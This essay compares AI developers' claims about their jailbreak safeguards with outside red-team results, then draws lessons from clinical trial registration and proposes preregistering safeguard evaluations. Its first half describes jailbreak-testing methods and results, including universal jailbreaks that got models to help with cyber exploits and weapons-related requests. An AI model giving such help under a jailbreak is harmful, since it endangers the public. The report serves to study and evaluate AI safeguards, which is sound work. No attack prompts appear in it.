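In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The researchers ran the same attacks on the developers' flagship models, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

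The team built 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful help on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them.

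| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

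The cost is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. An attacker without those tools would spend a different amount, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing models. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, and an attacker using this method might never find a universal jailbreak.

The highest cost is more than 240 times the lowest, but the attack counts alone support a smaller ratio. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. Against Grok 4.5, 63 in 1,000 worked, which is at least 21 times as many. Other inputs to the estimate, such as what each developer charges for its model, presumably account for the rest. FAR.AI also calculated the cost in other ways, which changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

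FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions, with two differences. It tested Gemini in the week of June 29 and the others two weeks later, and it screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in settings worked against Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best.

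The more serious limitation is that all the attacks were fixed scripts. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, but notes that they can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The clean results for Fable 5 and Sol therefore don't cover the attacks most likely to break them.

FAR.AI's automated grading was also strict. When the team checked 600 answers by hand, it found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If those error rates held for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Hundreds of attacks on Grok 4.5 still passed, so the grader probably misses fewer blatant answers. But an attack that worked on 80% of requests could easily have gone uncounted for any of the models.

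### How the results compare with developers' claims

Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market. FAR.AI's result is consistent with that claim, but FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Four models passed the test perfectly, so it can't show which of them is best. FAR.AI also ran its test about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so the result isn't evidence about the version Anthropic praised in June.

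OpenAI had called the safeguards for GPT-5.6 its most robust yet. FAR.AI's test suggests that they are strong, but it can't show whether they improved, because GPT-5.5 did equally well.

FAR.AI's results show that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak against well-known kinds of attack. FAR.AI does not compare these results with any claims by SpaceXAI or Google. To show that either company had exaggerated, it would need a specific claim that the results contradict.

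The results for Grok also show how easily a developer could report progress selectively. Ten expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A system card that covered only biology could truthfully have reported a large improvement.

### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

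Experts at the UK AI Security Institute develop new attacks for the model they are testing, often with substantial help from its developer. For one test of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning.

Before GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and also in longer tasks over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

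Directly after this, OpenAI writes that its final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. A hurried reader could easily think these included the institute's jailbreak.

The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute reported. It makes a stronger claim about the four private firms, saying it had mitigated all their findings. OpenAI says it generally retests after such fixes, but it doesn't report that the institute retested the launch version. The institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

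These findings don't clearly contradict OpenAI, which said it aimed to make attackers need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. A few hours of work by experts with inside information may or may not fit that description. If OpenAI had specified a number of hours and a level of access, the institute's result could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

Readers also can't tell from the times whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5, because "often within hours" could mean more or less than six hours. As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog listed no separate post about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the public account of this test comes mainly from OpenAI.

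Other work by the AI Security Institute supports developers' general claim that safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request, although all of this work still found vulnerabilities. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust. He also said his team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the latest models, depending on the company. He didn't name the companies, but the range fits FAR.AI's finding that safeguards vary greatly between them.

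### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. In one jailbreak test, it tried about 20 variations of each of 60 prohibited questions. Both companies had relaxed some outer safeguards for the exercise, so the test mainly measured the models' training.

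Claude's scores were slightly lower than those of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the difference. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had declined politely or steered the user towards something legitimate, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. OpenAI explained the error even though the raw scores made its own models look better.

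Anthropic also published results that favoured its rival. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly in the exercise, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Each company knew the other was about to publish findings on its models, which may have encouraged both to be fair. The weaknesses were also less embarrassing for OpenAI because it had just launched GPT-5, which its post said resisted misuse better.

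OpenAI warned that these comparisons were not exactly like-for-like. In another test, it replayed conversations that its red-teamers had devised to make OpenAI's models disobey higher-priority instructions. Claude did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI said it had expected because the examples targeted its own models. A company that tests a competitor's model with attacks designed for its own can therefore make the competitor's model look stronger than it is.

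### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, claimed that the model was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's policies while leaving the model able to do the task, and OpenAI reported that they found none.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it added mitigations. The insiders may have found weaknesses that the outside testers missed, since they had better access and could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They may also have counted jailbreaks that would not have met the outside firms' criteria. OpenAI reports no safeguard test of Astra by the UK institute, which had broken the safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

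SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how the safeguarded model handled biological requests, without searching for jailbreaks. OpenAI published the results alongside its own, so readers can compare an internal and an external test of the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe answers to severe biological requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to biological requests with both good and bad uses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
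| SecureBio: refusals of requests that it thought the model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI: harmless biological requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmless biological requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Both tests found that Astra was safer than Sol and refused slightly more harmless requests. An independent organisation thus supports OpenAI's claim of progress in biology. But SecureBio's scores for harmful requests are much lower than OpenAI's, even though SecureBio tested the safeguarded product and OpenAI tested only the model's training. This is most likely because they used different requests and disagreed about what a model should refuse. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers Sol did give varied considerably in risk.

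### What a gap can prove

A difference between a developer's result and an outside tester's is weak evidence of bias, because outside testers also disagree with each other. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute found them in both. Neither organisation sells these models, and ordinary differences between the tests could explain the disagreement.

The most obvious difference between the institute's testing and FAR.AI's is the method. The institute's experts kept looking until they found an attack that worked, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. For GPT-5.6, the institute also had inside information about the safeguards.

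The institute and FAR.AI also tested different versions of GPT-5.5's safeguards. FAR.AI ran its tests more than two months after the model's release, when OpenAI had already changed the safeguards in response to the institute's findings. The institute used malicious cyber requests from OpenAI, while FAR.AI wrote or adapted its own. Academic defences with no product behind them have also failed under adaptive attack, which suggests that testing methods, as well as commercial motives, may explain why outside testers find failures that developers miss.

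Even one company can get very different results for the same model. Sol's score of 94.3% on severe biological requests dates from July. In September, OpenAI tested Sol again, also without its outer safeguards, using attacks designed to break the company's earlier models. Sol resisted only 10.3% of those concerning severe biological risks, while Astra resisted 98.2%. The harder test is enough to explain Sol's drop, though OpenAI's interests had also changed by then, since a low score for Sol made Astra look better.

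An outsider could narrow down why its result differs from a developer's by removing the differences between their tests one at a time. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks succeed and an outsider reports 30%. The outsider repeats the test with the developer's limit on attempts and gets 14%, then switches to the version the developer tested and gets 9%. When both use the same grading rules, the figure falls to 5%. The remaining three percentage points could come from a difference in skill, so they are an upper limit on the effect of bias in running the test. But the developer might have chosen a low limit or a lenient grading rule because it wanted a good score, and in that case matching the tests hides part of the bias.

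A developer would look more clearly biased if it kept repeating a claim after receiving a valid outside result that contradicted it, because a difference in method would no longer be an excuse. It would also look more clearly biased if it consistently chose the more flattering option in dozens of separate decisions, although outsiders would need its internal records to see this.

If a developer says that no universal jailbreak exists and an outsider demonstrates one on the same version, the claim is false whatever the developer's motives were, and customers often don't need to know why the developer made it. The reason matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because more skilled testers would fix a lack of skill but might not fix a conflict of interest.

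### What outside testers gain

Outside testers have conflicts of interest too, because a dramatic failure attracts attention, funding and new clients, while a report that a safeguard held is less newsworthy. If 20 groups each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they had broken a model, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would do so, and that group would be the most likely to publish.

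A working jailbreak is easier to verify than a report that testers found none. The developer can run the attack and see whether it succeeds, even if the person who reported it is a competitor or wants publicity. Testers who report finding nothing may have searched badly or stopped early, and nobody can confirm their result by repeating a single attack. Outsiders can therefore exaggerate how serious a jailbreak is more easily than they can invent one.

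FAR.AI's launch post for the leaderboard, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contains an example of such exaggeration. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". But Timm and colleagues define the $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search were universal in only one domain, and not even the expert-built attacks included one that was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The wording may just be loose, but it makes the finding sound more alarming. The post also clearly warns that a clean result doesn't certify a model as secure.

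FAR.AI published its own minimum standard for safeguards with the leaderboard and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. FAR.AI would gain influence if they did. The standard is based on defences that leading developers already use, and the technical report cites Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. A standard built this way will tend to favour those developers, although it is reasonable to ask other companies to match proven methods.

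Paid work can bias a tester in developers' favour, since a firm that depends on them for fees or access has a reason not to embarrass them. FAR.AI tests models for developers. In its launch post, it calls the leaderboard independent but doesn't say whether any of the four ranked companies pays it. This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, and the differences are probably too large for mild favouritism to explain. Readers could judge better if FAR.AI briefly stated who pays it and for what.

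A government institute has no product to sell, but it needs to justify its funding, and finding jailbreaks is an obvious way to do that. Outside testers are also not fully independent of each other. Davies of the UK institute and Gleave of FAR.AI co-wrote a paper on attacking safeguards, so agreement between their organisations is slightly weaker confirmation than it appears.

### How to isolate the conflict of interest

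The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests one way to measure how much companies favour their own models. Suppose that companies A and B each test both companies' models. A's test puts A's model ahead by *D*ₐ points, and B's test puts A's model ahead by *D*ᵦ points. If each test favours its owner's model by the same amount *b*, then

*b* = (*D*ₐ − *D*ᵦ)/2.

If A's test puts A's model seven points ahead and B's test puts it one point behind, each company favours its own model by four points, half the eight-point gap between the results. Any real difference between the models shifts both results equally, so it doesn't change the gap. It doesn't matter if one test is harder overall, because each test is run on both models.

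The 2025 results can't supply these numbers, because the two companies tested different behaviours and scored them differently. Even if the tests matched, *b* would reflect other factors besides a conflict of interest. It would be higher if a company had trained its model to resist attacks like those in its own test, and lower if the company's testers had originally found those attacks by breaking its own model.

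A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the stake from these other influences. Researchers would give equally skilled red teams the same model version, access, requests and time. They would pay a randomly chosen half of the teams a fixed fee and promise the other half a bonus if the safeguards looked robust. A consistent difference between the two groups' reports would show the stake's effect.

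Such an experiment would probably need more expert teams than exist. If 30% of the teams without a stake reported a universal jailbreak and 20% of the teams with a stake did, researchers would need about 290 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cash bonus is also only a rough substitute for working at a company whose launch depends on the result.

Bias in grading would be much easier to study. Researchers could ask a developer's staff to grade answers from their own model and from competitors' models. For a random half of the answers, the researchers would show which company's model had written them. If the staff were more lenient towards their own model only when they could see its name, the difference would measure their bias. Some graders might recognise their model's style, which would make the bias look smaller than it is. The experiment would also miss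 any bias in which attacks the developer chooses, when it stops testing and what it publishes.

No one appears to have published either experiment for jailbreak safeguards. OpenAI's manual check of Claude's apparent failures came closest to the second, but the company doesn't say whether its reviewers knew which model wrote each answer.

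## What trial registration did in medicine

Drug companies have much the same conflict of interest as AI developers, because they run or pay for many of the trials of their own products. Researchers have measured the conflict's effects better in medicine than in AI, because drug companies also submit trials to a regulator whose files show what the journals left out. Since the 2000s, journals and governments have tried to limit the problem through trial registration, in which researchers publish a trial's plan before anyone knows its results.

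### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application for approval. In advance, it files its methods for collecting and analysing the data. Later it submits the results obtained by those methods, along with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. Doctors, however, mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, and for a long time companies could choose what to submit to those journals.

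*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with what journals published about them. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched for an article on each trial and, if it found none, asked the company whether one existed, eventually by certified letter.

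| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 out of 74 positive, or 51%. Unpublished trials account for about half of this gap. If every published article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have been positive. The other 11 "positive" articles switched outcomes: the trial's planned main outcome was not statistically significant, so the article highlighted a more favourable result instead. Nine of these articles left out the planned outcome.

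The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but by less than they appeared to in journal articles. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, an exaggeration of 32%. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner's team could not tell how much of this came from companies and researchers not submitting papers and how much from journals rejecting them.

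Reviews of many kinds of drug and device have also found that industry-sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor's product, though antidepressants could be an unusually bad case. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

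Industry studies were as good as others at randomising patients and following them up, and more of them had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these usual checks miss some of the bias. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak competitor or with too low a dose of a strong one. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they have good reason to expect to succeed, which would raise their success rate without any bias in the trials themselves.

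### How registration works

The people responsible for a clinical trial list it in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, before the first patient joins. The entry describes the trial's purpose, design and eligibility criteria. Outsiders then know that the trial exists, even if nobody publishes a paper about it.

The entry also names a primary outcome, the main result by which researchers will judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within five years. A trial usually measures many outcomes. If researchers test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes by the usual statistical standard, they have about a 22% chance of at least one significant result in the drug's favour. Naming the primary outcome in advance stops them from presenting that chance result as the one they were looking for, or at least lets readers catch them.

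Researchers also need to choose their methods of analysis in advance, because the same data can produce different results depending on choices such as how to count patients who drop out. Registry entries usually include little detail about these choices. The details are in the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, which US rules require sponsors to make public only when they submit results.

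Each registered trial receives a number, which researchers include in any article about it, so anyone can find the trial's plan in seconds. Without such numbers, Turner's team had to match articles to FDA files in 2008 by comparing doses, sample sizes and investigators' names. Some registries also set a deadline for posting results, so anyone can see when results are missing.

Two rules made registration common. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading journals, announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and they applied the rule from 2005. Registrations rose by 73% in five months that year, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update to the antidepressant study. The US Congress then passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which legally required registration for many trials.

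| | Journal editors' rule (2005) | US law (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone who wants to publish a trial in a participating journal | Those responsible for most trials of FDA-regulated products with a US connection, except the earliest safety and feasibility studies |
| Registration | Before the first patient joins | Within 21 days after the first patient joins |
| Results | No duty to post or publish them | In the public database within a year of the trial's completion, with limited exceptions |
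| Sanction | The journal rejects the paper | Public notice of the violation, fines and loss of federal grants |

The journals' rule has no legal force, so a company that never wants to publish can ignore it. But a company that might want to publish a success has to register before it knows whether the trial will succeed, so its failed trials also leave a public record. The US law also requires companies to report results, whether or not a journal publishes them.

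### Fewer positive results in heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

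Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the data, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing flattering outcomes, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the same drop. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and point out that routine heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials used tougher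 comparisons, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

The later trials also measured different things. By a rough count from the paper's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones measured success by a marker such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Drugs can often improve a marker without preventing deaths. But the share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from seven of 14 to one of 21, so the change in measures doesn't explain most of the drop.

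The timing of the trials is a more serious problem for the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them were probably registered after patients had joined. Late registration could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes when reporting results, but it could not show that they had chosen the outcome before the trial began.

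The expected success rate is also unclear. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials from across medicine (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the earlier heart trials succeeded surprisingly often and the later ones surprisingly rarely.

### Newer antidepressants

The 2022 update by Turner and colleagues is more convincing than a count of positive results because it again compares each article with the FDA's verdict. A change in how well the drugs worked would not by itself affect how accurately the articles described the trials. The update covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and articles reported all 15 as positive. Articles agreed with the FDA on seven (47%) of the 15 negative trials, up from 11% for the earlier drugs. The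 articles exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half the earlier figure.

All 22 trials with a registry number in the paper's list were published in a journal, but six of the eight without one were not. Among the negative trials, articles accurately described six of the eight registered ones but only one of the seven unregistered ones. The numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain much of the difference. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the overall improvement, but say that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

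A registry entry can't prevent a misleading report. The two registered trials with misleading reports both tested desvenlafaxine, and both were negative by the planned analysis. A single article combined their data, used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out, and emphasised a positive result.

### Comparing plans with articles

Registration deters outcome switching only if someone compares the article with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of every trial published over a few months in five leading medical journals, and wrote to the journal when they didn't match. All five journals had endorsed guidelines on accurate reporting.

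The project checked 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016 and found that 58 of them (87%) needed a correction letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, an average of more than five of each per trial.

These totals don't separate primary outcomes from secondary ones, and many of the changes may have been harmless. An article might leave out a minor measurement for lack of space, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan after a trial has begun. But the researchers could have told readers about the changes, and the journals had promised to check. A decade after the editors' rule took effect, the journals were still publishing articles that departed from the public plans without explanation.

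Journals have also enforced the registration rule unevenly. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that many journals officially supported the rule but still published trials registered late or not at all.

### Late and missing results

In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the 2007 law had no results in the public database. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, the campaign group TranspariMED cites a lower figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. It says the figures differ because the law is so badly written that officials have to study each trial's files to tell whether it applies.

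Researchers at the University of Oxford built the Bennett Institute's tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

Many sponsors also report late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit. In Europe, sponsors posted only 48% of results within the legal deadline, according to *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), and the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

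Missing trial results leave doctors with an incomplete record whatever the cause, but they don't show that anyone hid the results. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on an FDA law blog, accept that this may happen in a few cases. In their experience, though, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. TranspariMED likewise thinks university researchers rarely hide results deliberately and mostly lack a career incentive to report failures.

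The FDA has strong powers to enforce the law but has barely used them. It usually begins with a private warning, called a pre-notice, and can follow with a formal notice of noncompliance. It can then fine the sponsor up to $10,000 a day if the problem isn't corrected within 30 days of the formal notice. Wicks and Clissold report that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fines as of July.

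Campaigners had petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its pre-notices. The agency has continued to send warnings since the April announcement. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October.

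Experts disagree about whether reminders are enough. TranspariMED, which had suggested the mass mailing, says similar reminders from European regulators worked well, and it expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines.

### Which parts did the work

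The most useful product of registration is probably a complete list of trials. Turner's team could calculate that 31% of the antidepressant trials were missing from the journals only because the FDA had a list of all 74. Someone who had only the articles could at most have suspected that 94% positive results was too high. A registry gives the public a similar list, as long as sponsors have to register their trials before they know the results.

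A regulator that sees the plan and the raw data can also correct a misleading analysis, which a registry can't do. The FDA judged the antidepressant trials by their planned outcomes, even when the journal articles didn't use them. This protected the FDA's own decisions, but a regulator's access to the data helps others only if the regulator publishes what it finds. The FDA's reviews of the older drugs were so hard to get that Turner's team relied on copies colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and doctors kept prescribing based on the journal articles.

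Outsiders did most of the checking. Academics compared articles with FDA files and registry entries, and a university institute tracked overdue results. They did not need companies' permission, because the trial plans were public or obtainable by law. But outsiders can only embarrass people, so Goldacre's team could write to a journal but could not make it correct an article.

Penalties seem to work when someone applies them. The threat of rejection by leading journals raised registrations by 73% within months, and editors could carry it out without a hearing or an investigation. The FDA's formal notices also appear to work. The campaign group UAEM, which filed the petition for fines, found that the few notices issued by the time of its review had usually led sponsors to comply. But the FDA has issued only eight in about five years, while a single mailing in 2026 concerned more than 3,000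 trials, so a sponsor that ignores the deadline is unlikely to receive a notice.

Sponsors also seem to report more reliably when the regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news item from a society for regulatory professionals, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA requires, or companies promise, when it approves a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and had made the vast majority of the results public.

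None of these measures stops a company from designing a trial that its product is likely to win. A company can compare its drug with a weak competitor and still register the trial, follow the plan exactly and publish every result on time. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials attract more citations, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials that published it and 84% of those that did not.

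## Preregistering a safeguard evaluation

To preregister a test, a developer files a time-stamped plan before anyone knows the result, much as drug companies do for clinical trials. None of the AI laws described above requires preregistration for safeguard tests, but researchers have proposed it for AI evaluations in general. Most of what they propose would work for jailbreak tests with a few changes.

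Registration matters when a developer will use a test's result to justify a release or advertise its safeguards. The developer doesn't need to register its other tests. Its staff learn a lot about the safeguards by trying things without a plan, and they should keep doing so.

### Existing proposals

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, the reporting protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal. It divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first three, evaluators state the purpose of the test, define success by specific metrics, justify their choice of method and decide how to analyse the data. They then submit this plan to a time-stamped repository, where others can comment on it. After collecting and analysing the data, they complete the registration by explaining every departure from the plan and submitting a final report.

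Evaluators can change a preregistered plan after a pilot test or when the data contain something unexpected, as long as they document the change. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but readers have to judge whether a change corrected a mistake or made a bad result look better.

The protocol can handle adversarial tests. One of its worked examples is a red-teaming exercise in which testers look for prompts that make the old model GPT-3 produce many false statements. Carro and colleagues think the protocol will be most valuable to small and medium-sized teams that have no established way of running evaluations. Leading developers do have one, and their main problem is that they have a stake in the result.

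In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting what models can do in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Outsiders can use the standard to grade a developer's report criterion by criterion. One criterion requires the developer to state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this means a developer can get full credit even if it says it registered nothing.

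McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented developer. Before testing, it writes to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI and promises to raise the model's risk level if the results meet at least three of five conditions. One condition is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

This idea is valuable for safeguard tests because it ties the result to a decision. If a plan specifies only how to measure robustness, a developer can accurately report a terrible score and release the model anyway. STREAM covers capability benchmarks, not safeguards, although McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the same considerations apply to red-teaming.

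The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers at Princeton University, says the draft recommends that evaluators define their objectives, choose suitable benchmarks, document their settings, track results, look for bugs, quantify uncertainty, share details and qualify their claims.

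Neither the notice nor the Princeton comment mentions preregistration. An evaluator who follows the steps in order will have a plan before the test begins, but outsiders can't confirm this without a dated deposit.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies, published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. The guide recommends that evaluators who adjust a test between runs record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. If developers published such a log for their safeguard tests, readers would learn much of what they are supposed to learn from registration, including how many versions of the test came before the reported one. But the guide explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming. The network may cover them in later publications, and CAISI also expects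 to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

### How rarely evaluators preregister

Gringras, who registered his own experiment on scaffolds, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It is also rare in the rest of AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

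Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. However, this is weak evidence that nobody registers plans. The team left decisions made before a test outside the database's scope because it expected other systems to record them. Most of the data comes from two existing databases, neither of which lists a field for preregistration, so a registered plan could easily have been missed. The entries also describe benchmarks, while a safeguard registration would describe one test of one product.

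*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) urges conferences and journals to encourage or require registration. At a minimum, they should ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why not. Reviewers should ask how many configurations the authors tried, and authors should present unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary.

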